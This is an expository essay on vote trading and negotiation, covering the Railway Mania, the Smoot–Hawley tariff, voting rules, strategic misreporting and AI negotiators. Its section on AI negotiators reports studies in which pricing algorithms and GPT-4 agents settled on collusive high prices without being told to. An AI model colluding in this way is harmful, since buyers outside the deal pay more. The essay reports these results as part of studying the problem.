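*Private Benefits, Public Vices*, by Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, examines vote trading in the British Parliament during the Railway Mania, a boom in investment in new lines in the 1840s. A railway company needed an Act of Parliament before it could start building. Almost 720 bills came before Parliament in the 1845 and 1846 sessions, and the House of Commons approved roughly half. Parliament's rules determined which members could usefully trade votes on railways, which makes the trading unusually easy to study.

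Many MPs had a stake in these bills, as investors or because a line would run through their constituency. Parliament therefore sent each group of competing bills to a committee of five MPs with no personal or local interest in them, and the full House almost always accepted the committee's decision. This stopped MPs from judging their own railways, but they could still help each other. The Sun newspaper pointed out in 1847 that the member for Yorkshire might judge a bill for Cornwall while the member for Cornwall judged one for Yorkshire.

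In 1846, for example, Viscount Pollington sat on the committee for a railway through Guildford. Guildford's MP, Ross Donnelly Mangles, had several thousand pounds invested in that railway, and he sat on the committee for a line that would benefit Pollington's constituency. Both committees approved the lines. The two men had the opportunity to make a deal, though this doesn't prove that they did.

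Esteves and Geisler Mesevage used shareholder lists, planned routes and committee records to find every case in which two or three MPs could have traded favours in this way. They then tested whether an MP's railways did better when those of his possible trading partners did better. The link was strong in both sessions, and it implies that vote trading added about 73 railways, a quarter of all those Parliament approved in Great Britain over the two years.

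This is better evidence of trading than the studies of Congress. The MPs had invested and the companies had chosen their routes before anyone knew who would sit on which committee. Possible trading partners were no more alike in party, education or business ties than would be expected by chance. The quality of the projects, as government engineers judged it in 1845, could not explain the result either.

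The evidence of harm is weaker. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage compared the share prices of companies that a trade could have helped with those of companies that it couldn't. In their preferred model, the possible beneficiaries of trading were worth 16% less relative to their capital. The researchers then assumed that trading was responsible for a quarter of all 393 railways approved, including those in Ireland, and that each had the average capital of £0.4 million:

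393 × 0.25 × £0.4 million × 0.16 ≈ £6.3 million

That was a little over 1% of GDP. On more cautious assumptions about how much money the companies raised, the loss was about a third of 1%.

Only 31 companies had usable share prices, and the result depends on the statistical model. A simple comparison gives a difference of about 1%, which could easily be chance. Some of the shareholders' losses were gains for the promoters, contractors and landowners who received their money. The shareholders had also chosen to invest, unlike the farmers who had to pay tax for other people's roads.

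The country may have borne a larger cost. The historian Mark Casson estimates that 13,000 miles of track could have brought the same benefits as the roughly 20,000 miles that companies built. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage leave open how much of this waste vote trading caused.

### The Smoot–Hawley tariff

US senators faced similar accusations over the Tariff Act of 1930, known as Smoot–Hawley. *The Hawley-Smoot Tariff and the Great Depression, 1928–1932* (Irwin, 2017) describes how a plan to help farmers became a law that set duties on almost 3,300 products. Democrats and Midwestern Republicans in the Senate first cut many of the proposed duties on industrial goods, but the Senate voted again in March 1930 and reversed many of these decisions. It also raised the sugar duty to $2.50 per hundredweight, less than two months after returning it to its 1922 level of $1.75. Senator Robert La Follette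 called the bill the product of "a series of deals, conceived in secret, but executed in public".

Douglas Irwin and Randall Kroszner tested this accusation in *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* by examining votes on sugar, lumber, cement, glass and oil, the products named in the alleged deal. For four of the five products, the strength of the industry in a senator's state helped predict the vote, according to Dye and Sicotte's *The Institutional Determinants of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* (2005). Using Stratmann's method, Irwin and Kroszner also found signs that supporters of the different industries had traded votes.

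According to Irwin, as quoted in Carolina Journal, Senator Reed Smoot of sugar-growing Utah persuaded nine colleagues to change their votes on sugar as part of a trade that also gave more protection to the other four industries.

Other researchers think that party loyalty explains the tariff better. The final Senate vote was 44 to 42, with only five Democrats in favour. Two studies that Dye and Sicotte discuss found that a member's party strongly predicted their votes and that local industries made little difference. Dye and Sicotte argue that these studies disagree with those that found vote trading partly because they cover different stages. In the final vote, members had to accept or reject the whole package, but when they voted on amendments, they could trade votes on single products. One of the party-line studies also included amendments, though, so this can't be the whole explanation.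 Irwin and Kroszner were also more likely to find vote trading because they chose products where senators had already alleged it.

The evidence is clearer on who paid for the tariff. Economists at the University of Wisconsin calculated at the time that the sugar duty had cost Americans $289 million in 1928, and that the new law would raise this to $384 million a year. Foreign producers also lost sales. Imports subject to duty fell by 34% in the three months after the law took effect, while duty-free imports fell by 14%. From this difference, Irwin estimates that the law cut dutiable imports by about 20% and total imports by about 7%.

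Vote trading caused only part of this harm. The House had passed a bill with higher duties before the Senate's alleged trades, and the committee that merged the two versions generally chose the House's rates, so many duties would probably have risen without the trades. Irwin attributes the Great Depression mainly to monetary and financial problems, not to the tariff, which many people blamed. Irwin also finds that the law accounted for only a third of the rise in the average tariff between 1929 and 1932. Falling prices caused the rest, because many duties were fixed amounts per pound or ton and so became a larger share of the price.

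There is good evidence that vote trading got many railways approved in Britain, but the size of the harm is uncertain. In the United States, the tariff clearly hurt consumers and foreign producers, but the studies don't separate the harm done by vote trading from the harm done by Republican policy.

### Who is missing from the table

The House committee that drafted the tariff heard from 1,100 people, mostly producers who wanted higher duties or no cuts. In 1935, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider explained that a duty gives a few producers a large gain while spreading its cost over many buyers who barely notice it. Sugar cost Americans $95 million more a year, or about 77 cents for each of roughly 123 million people. A sugar company could afford to send someone to Washington to argue for the duty, but a shopper had little reason to go there over 77 cents.

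Adult shoppers could at least vote, unlike many of the people such deals affect. Most adults in Britain had no vote in the 1840s, and foreigners usually have none either. The Senate committee did collect a volume of protests from other countries, though, and foreign governments can raise their own tariffs in response, as many did in the early 1930s.

People who haven't been born yet can't protest or retaliate. The lines Parliament approved in the 1840s were still part of the British railway network in the twentieth century, so a bad decision could affect passengers for generations. Harm to future people is also hard to define. A major policy changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born. Someone born because of the policy would not have existed without it, so it's hard to say the policy made that person worse off, even if people in general could have had much better lives. Philosophers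 call this the non-identity problem.

In bargaining, animals depend entirely on people who care about them. They gain from Ord's trade between Victoria and Paul because Victoria values their welfare. But the pork producers who wanted the 2026 farm bill to override state rules on pigs' living space were asking for a deal that would harm the pigs. The pigs' interests could affect the negotiations only if a legislator, or enough voters, cared about them.

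### Requiring more people to agree

Buchanan and Tullock thought that larger majorities could protect outsiders. In the township, a coalition of 51 farmers gains from repairs that cost $100 each, even if each farmer values his own repair at only $52. If 80 farmers must agree, each pays $80, so a repair has to be worth more than $80 to the farmer who gets it. If all 100 must agree, it has to be worth more than the full $100.

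But getting more people to agree takes time and effort. Buchanan and Tullock recommended requiring the majority that minimizes the total of time, effort and losses to outsiders. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen, 2024) shows that their model can have more than one optimal majority.

Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, compare simple majority rule with unanimity. In one of their examples, three voters decide on three projects:

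| Project | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −4 | −4 | 2 | −6 |
| Q | 5 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| R | −4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Under majority rule, only R passes if nobody trades, for a total of 3. But voters 1 and 3 can agree to pass P and Q as well. Each of them gains 1, voter 2 loses 6, and the total falls to −1. Under unanimity nothing passes without a trade, but all three voters will agree to pass Q and R together, which gives them 1, 2 and 2.

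Charroin and Vanberg then simulated 10,000 random sets of projects for each of several committee sizes and numbers of projects. With five voters who never traded, majority rule produced six times the benefits of unanimity. When the voters traded over 18 projects, unanimity produced more, by 4.84 to 2.98 on the same scale, because trading halved the benefits of majority rule. When they traded over nine projects, the two rules produced about equal benefits. The simulated voters knew everyone's preferences and could make deals without time or effort, so the results leave out the main drawback of unanimity, which is the difficulty of getting everyone to agree.

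Real people caused less damage in a laboratory experiment at Heidelberg University, where 144 participants voted on projects in groups of three, half of them under each rule. They could discuss deals in a chat but didn't have to keep their promises. Under majority rule, they made about 45% of the predicted deals that would increase the group's total earnings, but only 22% of those that would reduce them. Charroin and Vanberg suggest that participants were reluctant to hurt others. But the harmful deals also tended to offer the traders less. In an analysis that controls for the traders' own gains, a deal's effect on the whole group no longer helps predict whether they made it.

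Under unanimity, no project passed in 24% of cases, and participants took an average of 87 seconds to confirm their votes, compared with 61 under majority rule. But groups under unanimity more often reached outcomes that were good for everyone.

A unanimity rule also gives each member a reason to hold out for more. Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, analyse a bargaining game in which only the responders know their own fallbacks. They find that the proposer has to offer more for each vote under unanimity because responders benefit from appearing to have a good fallback. But *Unanimity versus majority* (2026) shows that when the proposer doesn't know how much each responder needs, a reform sometimes has a better chance of passing under unanimity than under majority rule.

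The more basic limitation is that unanimity protects only people who have a vote. Britain's railway committees never reported a divided decision, which suggests that their members reached a consensus each time, but this did not protect people who weren't on the committees.

### Vetoes, payments and public terms

A legislature could keep majority rule but let the people most affected block a decision. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe propose adding a veto to majority rule when a group wants to pass only reforms that leave nobody worse off. They argue that this combines the advantages of majority rule and unanimity. Such a veto is most practical when a few people have a lot to lose and everyone knows who they are. If thousands of people each have a small stake, one of them will almost certainly refuse or demand a payment. Future people and animals would need someone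 to use the veto for them, and that person might have other interests.

Compensation is more flexible. If A and B have to cover C's full loss, they will go ahead when that loss is 20 and give up when it is 70, as the compensation test recommends. But somebody has to establish C's loss, and C has a reason to exaggerate it. Compensation also works badly for small, widespread losses, since sending every American 77 cents might cost more than 77 cents per person.

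Publishing the terms of a deal is easier, and it gives outsiders a chance to object. But the Smoot–Hawley tariff became law even though senators denounced the deals on the Senate floor, 1,028 economists signed a statement against higher tariffs, and 238 of 324 newspapers in one survey thought the tariff was not in the national interest. Publicity can also make bargaining harder, because negotiators may not want their own side to see them make concessions. Publishing a draft before it becomes binding therefore seems better than publishing every offer.

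In 1934, Congress let the president negotiate tariff cuts with other countries without seeking its approval for each agreement (Irwin 1998, *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements*). This brought foreign governments into the bargaining and gave American exporters something to gain from lower tariffs at home. The immediate benefits were modest. The average tariff had fallen sharply by 1948, but Irwin attributes most of the fall to rising import prices.

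### What AI negotiators change

The participants in Heidelberg missed complicated deals, distrusted each other and perhaps felt bad about hurting the third player. An AI delegate could find more complicated deals, but it might not avoid harmful ones unless instructed to consider outsiders.

Some of the most direct evidence on harm to people outside a trade comes from studies of pricing. Sellers gain if they all keep their prices high, and buyers have no say. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than they would have under normal competition. If one cut its price, its rival did the same for a while, and then both prices gradually rose again.

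Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found similar behaviour in language models in their 2024 paper *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They told agents based on GPT-4 to maximise their own firm's long-run profit. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were lower, for example, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

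High prices usually fail the compensation test because buyers lose more than sellers gain. Suppose a product costs $1 to make, and people buy 100 units at $1 but only 60 at $1.50. At the higher price, sellers gain $30, all of it from the people who still buy. Those who stop buying lose about $10 more, if sales fall steadily as the price rises. Buyers therefore lose about $40 in total, and sellers could not fully compensate them even by handing over all their extra profit.

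The buyers in both of these experiments were formulas. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied competition for real buyers among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had no record of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from changes in how the stations set their prices.

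This is weak evidence about bargaining between groups with different values. The pricing systems repeatedly chose a single number and did not negotiate an agreement, and GPT-4 is far less capable than current models. Experiments with AI negotiators usually measure outcomes for the parties to the negotiation. In Zhu and colleagues' chip game, players without AI help also benefited when others used it, but those players were also trading.

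Hale and Gratch's experiment shows how easy it is to overlook people outside a trade. The trade that would have helped both sides of the jersey dispute included taking down the buyer's bad review. If the review was accurate, future customers would have lost a useful warning. The experiment included no future customers, so this deal would have counted as a success for the AI mediator. Researchers could add a third player who loses from some deals and see whether the mediator still recommends them.

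## Why groups misstate what they care about most

The AI mediator in the jersey dispute could see how many points each side had assigned to each issue. Outside the laboratory, a mediator would have to ask each group what it cares about most. Many groups would find this hard to answer, and even a group that knows its priorities can gain by lying about them, because its answer affects what it gets.

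### How a lie pays

Suppose groups A and B both get nothing if they fail to agree, so their fallbacks are zero. Each tells a mediator how it divides its 100 points between X and Y. The mediator then picks the settlement with the largest product of reported gains:

(A's points − A's fallback) × (B's points − B's fallback)

John Nash proposed this rule in 1950, and economists call the result the Nash bargaining solution. A settlement that gives one side nothing has a product of zero, so the mediator avoids very lopsided deals. Doubling all of one side's numbers doubles every product, which leaves the choice unchanged, so the mediator doesn't have to decide whether a point means as much to A as to B.

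If both groups are honest, A wins X and B wins Y, for a product of 80 × 70 = 5,600. But suppose A reports 40 points on X and 60 on Y. Based on that report, the swap is worth only 40 to A, and the product is 2,800. Adding a sixth of Y to A's share raises the product to 50 × 58.3, or about 2,917, which is the highest available. A's true score rises from 80 to 83.3, and B's falls from 70 to 58.3.

B can play the same trick by claiming to put 60 points on X and 40 on Y. The table gives the true scores in each case:

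| | B is honest | B claims 60 on X, 40 on Y |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A 80, B 70 | A 66.7, B 75 |
| A claims 40 on X, 60 on Y | A 83.3, B 58.3 | A 20, B 30 |

If both lie, the mediator gives each group the wrong issue, and both do far worse than under an even split. Each group therefore gains from lying only if the other is honest. With these numbers, A should risk the lie only if it thinks the chance that B is lying too is less than one in fifteen.

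A's best lie is to claim almost the same priorities as B. If A reports just over 30 points for X, the mediator gives it all of X and nearly two sevenths of Y. A then gets about 85.7 points and B about 50, so B gains almost nothing over an even split. But if A misjudges B slightly and reports 29, A appears to care more about Y than B does, and A's true score drops to 14.3. Lying therefore becomes safer for A as it learns more about B's priorities.

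A can also exaggerate its fallback. If A claims it could get 70 points without a deal, when it would really get none, an honest B loses a quarter of Y.

Another tactic is to invent a demand and then trade it away. Suppose there is a third issue, Z, which is worth 20 points to B on the same scale and nothing to A. An honest A would let B have Z. But A could pretend to oppose B on Z, then offer to give way in return for a quarter of Y. That quarter is worth 5 points to A and 17.5 to B. B still does slightly better by accepting than by losing Z, so it gives up part of Y to get something an honest A would have let it have anyway. Ord's problem of counterfactual trust is similar, since Victoria can't tell whether Paul would have given up meat without her donations.

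### What the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that in a simple sale, a mediator can reward honesty only by giving something else up.

Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible item. Each knows what the item is worth to them, but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, and their ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a sale would benefit both. The theorem also assumes that the parties can pay each other and care only about their expected gain in money. Under these conditions, no rule can do all of the following:

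- make the sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does
- make honesty each party's best strategy when the other is honest
- ensure that neither party expects to lose by taking part
- work without money from outside

Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005) gives an example that shows why bargainers misstate their values. An item is equally likely to be worth $10, $30, $50, $70 or $90 to the seller, and $20, $40, $60, $80 or $100 to the buyer. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the item at $10 gains $25 on average by being honest too. By claiming $50, the same seller loses the sale when the buyer's value is $20 or $40 but gets a better price otherwise, and gains $33 on average.

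A different pricing rule could give both sides a reason to answer honestly, but it would cost more than the sales create. A seller who values the item at $90 sells to one buyer in five and must at least break even. A seller at $70 could claim $90 and make $20 more than the $90 seller on each of those sales, so an honest answer has to earn this seller at least $4 per negotiation on average. Repeating the argument gives at least $12 for a seller at $50, $24 at $30 and $40 at $10. The average across sellers is $16, and buyers need the same. Honest answers from both sides therefore require at least $32 per negotiation, but the sales create only $22 on average. Someone else would have to supply the missing $10, or some sales that would benefit both sides would have to fall through.

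The theorem implies only that some worthwhile deals will fail, not that most will. It doesn't apply if everyone already knows that a deal would benefit both sides. If the buyer and seller in the first section's house sale knew each other's limits, they could settle on the price halfway between those limits without asking each other anything. Similarly, if everyone knows that A cares more about X and B cares more about Y, a mediator can recommend the swap without collecting any points.

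The theorem doesn't apply to most trades across issues, because no money changes hands, but it does apply to some trades of votes for money. Casella and Macé describe an experiment in which the leader of a three-person majority could sell the decision to the leader of a two-person minority. As the theorem predicts, the minority bought the decision less often than would have been best for the whole group, but the group still did better than under plain majority rule.

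Even when no money is involved, groups have a reason to lie about how much they care. Engelmann and Grimm (2006), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints?*, imagine two parties in coalition talks who disagree on every topic. Each topic is equally likely to matter a little or twice as much to each party, and only that party knows which. The party that claims to care more gets its way, and a coin toss settles ties. If winning a minor topic is worth 8 points and winning a major one is worth 16, two honest parties average 7 points per topic, and two parties that always claim to care a lot average 6. If only one party exaggerates, it averages 9 and the honest party averages 4. Exaggerating is therefore the better choice whatever the other party does.

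A and B at least had to divide 100 points, so neither could claim that everything was vital, but the coalition parties had no such limit. Several economists have tried to solve the problem by imposing one.

### Linking many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein solve this problem by settling many decisions together and limiting how often people can report each level of support or opposition. Suppose two people vote on 100 proposals. Each person is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, and equally likely to feel mildly or strongly about it. Each must report strong support for 25 proposals, mild support for 25, mild opposition to 25 and strong opposition to 25. The mediator then decides every proposal as if the reports were true. Anyone who pretends to feel strongly about a minor proposal has one fewer strong report left for a proposal that matters to them.

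The ration forces a few lies, because someone who strongly supports 30 of the proposals has to understate their support for five of them. The share of forced lies shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions, so quadrupling the number of decisions about halves it. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows, the result approaches what the mediator could achieve if it knew everyone's preferences. People who are as honest as the ration allows get close to their fair share even if the others lie. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate honesty, but the theorem still holds.

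The method also works for sales like the one between the $10 seller and the $20 buyer, if the two have many items to trade. *A note on linked bargaining* offers a refined version in which the losses shrink much faster, at an exponential rate. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which is about a single sale. With any finite number of items, some gains are still lost.

An unlucky party could lose from taking part. A seller who happened to value almost every item at $70 or more would still have to claim low values for many of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let each party reject the whole package at the end, but not individual decisions. Otherwise, people could lie about some decisions and then back out of the ones that went badly.

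In Engelmann and Grimm's experiment, participants played the coalition game for 40 rounds, with new partners drawn at random. They overwhelmingly exaggerated when they could claim to care a lot in every round, but captured nearly all of the achievable gains when they could do so in only 20. The researchers also tested whether people would limit their own claims to maintain a good relationship. Keeping the same partner throughout did not significantly increase honesty, but letting people choose their partners did.

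In the laboratory, the experimenters could set the ration easily because they had decided how often each topic would matter. Nobody knows how often each topic matters to a real political party. Engelmann and Grimm point out that a party could claim to care a lot about almost everything to win a larger ration, so it would lie before the ration is set instead of after. The theory also needs many independent decisions of a similar kind, and a conflict over Jerusalem can't be linked to a hundred others like it.

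### Storable votes

Storable votes, which Alessandra Casella developed for committees and elections, are a simpler kind of budget. Each voter gets the same number of votes to spread over several decisions and can put more on the decisions they care about most. Nobody has to know how strongly people usually feel before setting the budget.

With two groups and two issues, this can produce a trade without any negotiation. Suppose A and B each have six votes, whoever casts more votes on an issue wins it, and a coin toss settles ties. A puts all six votes on X and B puts all six on Y, so A gets 80 points and B gets 70. Neither could do better by voting differently, whatever it expects the other to do. A can still pretend to care about Z, which might frighten B into wasting votes there, but A would have to use its own votes to carry out the threat.

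The method fails when both groups have the same top priority. If B values X at 60 points and Y at 40, both groups put all their votes on X, and coin tosses decide both issues, so each group expects 50 points. They miss the better deal from the first section, in which B takes all of Y and a quarter of X.

Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009), in *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, tested this form of voting in Barcelona with 162 students. The students met in random pairs for 50 rounds and disagreed on every issue. Each knew only their own values, which always added up to 600 euro cents, and had six votes to spread over two, three or six issues. The researchers counted gains from the result of tossing a coin for every issue:

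| | Two issues | Three issues | Six issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains the students achieved | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| Share predicted by theory | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Outcomes that no other outcome could improve for both | 94% | 89% | 67% |

A budget of votes can work well without making people fully honest, as long as they still rank the issues correctly. The students did well even though, in the games with two and six issues, they became less likely over time to spread their votes in proportion to their values. With two issues, almost 90% were putting all their votes on their favourite by the end. But they very rarely put fewer votes on an issue they cared about more. The researchers calculated that this habit alone would achieve more than 70% of the possible gains, even if people otherwise voted at random.

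In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested a version in which groups of two, three or six students voted on proposals one at a time, without knowing how much they would care about the next one. The groups' earnings matched the theory almost perfectly, although few students followed its exact strategy. With two proposals, the theory predicted that groups of six would achieve 86.5% of the possible surplus with storable votes and 80.8% with ordinary ones. For groups of three, it predicted that ordinary votes would do at least as well as storable ones, achieving 85.7%. With only three voters, a majority already settles most disagreements sensibly, and storable votes can leave people with unequal numbers of votes for later proposals.

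### Quadratic voting with a fixed budget

In a large electorate, people with storable votes should usually put all of them on one decision, so no one can learn their other priorities from how they vote. Quadratic voting discourages this by requiring more credits for each extra vote on the same issue. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 in total and three take 9.

Some versions charge real money for votes. *One Man, One Bid* (2016) shows that these versions can approach the best possible result as the number of voters grows, but richer people can afford more votes. Giving everyone the same number of credits, which they can spend only on votes, removes this advantage.

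Suppose A and B are types of voter in a large electorate, and each voter has 100 credits to spend on X and Y. If voters think every extra vote is equally likely to matter, they buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Each type A voter buys about 9.7 votes on X and 2.4 on Y, a ratio of four to one, the same as 80 to 20. Each type B voter buys about 3.9 on X and 9.2 on Y. With equal numbers of both types, A's side wins X and B's side wins Y.

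The assumption that every vote is equally likely to matter is only roughly true. Groups can also cheat by cooperating. Casella and Macé describe two voters who want the same outcome on two issues but care more about different ones. Acting alone, each spends 4 credits on two votes for their favourite. If each instead buys one vote on both issues, each issue still gets two votes, but each voter spends only 2 credits. This brings back vote trading in another form, and AI delegates that could quickly find such partners would make it more common.

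In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) tested both kinds of budget on four propositions prepared for California's 2016 ballot, on bilingual education, immigration, teachers' tenure and public bonds. The 647 Californians they recruited first voted normally and divided 100 points between the propositions. Half then received one extra vote to add to any proposition. The rest used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could vote on all four propositions or vote on fewer and give each vote more weight.

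All four results were the same as under majority rule. To estimate what would happen in similar elections, the researchers drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group of respondents. A minority won at least one proposition in about 35% of the simulations with an extra vote and 30% of those with quadratic voting. On average, the extra vote raised the share of possible gains from 71% to 85%, and quadratic voting raised it from 94% to 98%. The different starting points came from small chance differences between the two groups, so these figures don't show which system is better.

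The improvements were not statistically significant. In simulations using people's actual votes, the group ended up worse off in 28% of the cases where the extra vote let a minority win something, and in 36% of those where quadratic voting did. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. Under quadratic voting, 40% cast a single heavy vote, but according to the theory, only 24% should have.

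### Why budgets look better than vote trading

Casella and Macé consider these systems more promising than vote trading because people trade only with themselves, so they don't have to find a partner or trust anyone. Storable votes also help people in the minority on every issue, whose votes have no value to others in an ordinary trade.

The systems also deal better with harm to outsiders. In Riker and Brams's example, two voters could make a deal to defeat a proposal that the third wanted badly, and the third had no say in it. With a budget, the third voter can put extra votes on that proposal. A minority usually wins only when it cares a lot and the majority cares little, which is when Buchanan and Tullock thought trading would help. But people without a vote remain unprotected, and giving everyone the same budget assumes that they all have the same amount at stake overall.

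Casella and Macé hope only for modest, reliable gains over majority rule. That seems right, since majority rule already did well in the California data and people understand it. Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote?*, also found in an experiment that the theoretically best decision rule performed less reliably than simple majority voting.

### What AI can add

AI could make it much cheaper to find out what people care about by asking thousands of a group's members how much of Y they would give up for a little more of X. If the typical answer is four units of Y for one of X, the group's weights are 80 for X and 20 for Y. People might answer such questions more consistently than they would divide 100 points between the issues. The questions could also help an honest group whose members have never compared the issues.

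They would not stop a dishonest one. If A's leaders know how the mediator will use the answers, they can tell their members what to say, and A still gains by appearing to care more about Y. AI could make lying more attractive. A's best lie was risky because it depended on a close estimate of B's priorities. An AI could provide that estimate by studying B's speeches, spending and past votes.

The mediator could study A in the same way. Behaviour is harder to fake than an answer, especially when it takes money or time. In this example, a rough estimate would be enough. If B is honest, A gains nothing from its lie unless it reports fewer than 50 points for X. A mediator that estimated A's weight on X at 75 and rejected any report more than 15 points away would therefore make the lie useless. But a group that expects the mediator to watch it can change its behaviour in advance. Past behaviour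 can also mislead, since a legislator may have voted for a bill only as part of a trade.

A confidential program could solve a different problem, the fear that an opponent will exploit whatever it learns. If both sides told a trusted program their fallbacks and priorities, and it revealed only a proposed deal or the fact that none existed, they could find deals they would otherwise be afraid to look for.

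However, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still applies when reports are confidential, because it already allows for a perfectly trustworthy mediator who keeps every secret. The seller who claimed $50 lied because the mediator used the answer to set the price, not for fear of a leak. Any program that gives a party a better deal for misreporting its priorities creates the same temptation, however securely it stores the report.

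AI may therefore help most by making budgets practical. People would find it tedious to track hundreds of small decisions between two groups over several years, but a program could do this and limit how often each group can claim that something is vital. The groups would still have to agree on the limits.

### Language models with secrets

Two large studies in 2026 tested how language models bargain with private information. Both involved prices or supply contracts, so they are closer to the sale Myerson and Satterthwaite modeled than to a trade between groups with different values.

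Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five language models from 2025 in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. A buyer and a seller haggled over a product for up to ten rounds, and each knew only its own price limit. In two thirds of the cases, some price would have benefited both. The models reached a deal in 86% to 98% of those cases, depending on the model and its role, so private information prevented relatively few of these sales.

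Hiding one's limit was profitable. OpenAI's o3 did best as a seller. Its first asking price averaged about three times the lowest price it could accept, compared with about twice for the other models. It then made large concessions, closed 95.6% of the possible deals and took 77% of the surplus in them. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, which revealed how much it could pay. It got only 24% of the surplus and closed the fewest deals of any buyer. The instructions encouraged every model to open aggressively, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave without that encouragement. But the results give a company little reason to tell its delegate to be frank about its limit.

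In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how much demand there was for the product. Across 9,840 negotiations, nine models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay. They took almost three rounds on average, whereas fully rational bargainers would have needed about 1.25. Under the study's assumptions about the cost of waiting, the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus. The most capable models took more rounds than the weakest ones but still created more value, so Liang and Xu think these models used the extra offers to search for better contracts.

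## Whether cheaper bargaining and firmer contracts lead to better deals

Delay is only one of the transaction costs that can use up the gains from a deal. Much of the hope for AI-mediated trade rests on cutting all of these costs, and on an argument about bargaining by the economist Ronald Coase.

### Coase's argument

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) discusses a London confectioner who had used noisy machinery for decades. A doctor then built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen and couldn't hear his patients' chests over the noise. A court ordered the confectioner to stop, but Coase pointed out that the two men could still have changed the outcome by making a deal.

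Suppose the machinery was worth £100 a year to the confectioner and quiet was worth £60 a year to the doctor. The doctor won the right to quiet, but he would accept anything above £60 to put up with the noise, and the confectioner would pay up to £100. If the confectioner had won instead, he would have kept the machinery running, because the doctor wouldn't have offered enough to stop him. The machinery runs in both cases, and the ruling only decides whether the confectioner has to pay. If quiet were worth more than the machinery, the machinery would stop in both cases.

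This argument assumes that it is clear who holds the right, that bargaining costs next to nothing, and that the parties can enforce the deal. If negotiating cost the two men £50, they would give up on a deal that was worth only £40 to them, and the court's ruling would stand. Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), Coase didn't consider this argument his main point, and spent about two thirds of his article on a world in which coordination is costly. The economist George Stigler later named the argument the Coase theorem.

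Economists still disagree about how to state the theorem. Medema's version has two parts. If people are rational and bargaining is free, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. That outcome will be the *same* regardless of who holds the rights only under further conditions, including that a lack of money doesn't stop anyone from expressing how much they care.

### What AI agents could make cheaper

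Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote his essay in a personal capacity, thinks AI delegates could bring everyday life much closer to Coase's premises. In one of his examples, your delegate charges diesel trucks a high price to enter your street because your child has asthma. A delivery truck's delegate compares this fee with the cost of a detour, while a neighbour in labour enters free. No human would haggle over a single truck, so today a city must either ban trucks or let them all in.

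In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi and four other economists make a similar prediction about markets. The table lists the savings that they and Krier expect and the problems that would remain.

| Cost | How AI could lower it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | Checks thousands of possible partners at once | Everyone receives far more offers |
| Haggling | Runs many negotiations at once, for months if necessary | Each side still gains by hiding what it would accept |
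| Drafting | Writes terms for deals too small to justify a lawyer | Nobody can foresee every case |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Checks compliance constantly and releases payments automatically | Someone must have power over a party that refuses |

AI could also make some questions safer to ask. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because asking reveals something about her plans. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides could commit in advance to having their agents ask every legally permitted question, so that asking any one of them reveals nothing. Political negotiators have a similar problem because a party that asks what it could get for a concession appears ready to make one. If delegates routinely asked about every possible concession, asking would no longer be a sign of weakness.

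Very small deals could become worthwhile too. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild expects markets in goods that cost less than a cent. Such markets would be useless if a person had to approve each purchase. But these are all predictions, and Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall.

### Who holds the rights

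Krier accepts that easier bargaining can't determine whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He would start from existing law and let democratic politics change it. This works well enough for disputes over trucks, but many groups with different values disagree about which rights people should start with. Two peoples who claim the same land can still bargain from what each controls now, but one may feel it is buying back its own property.

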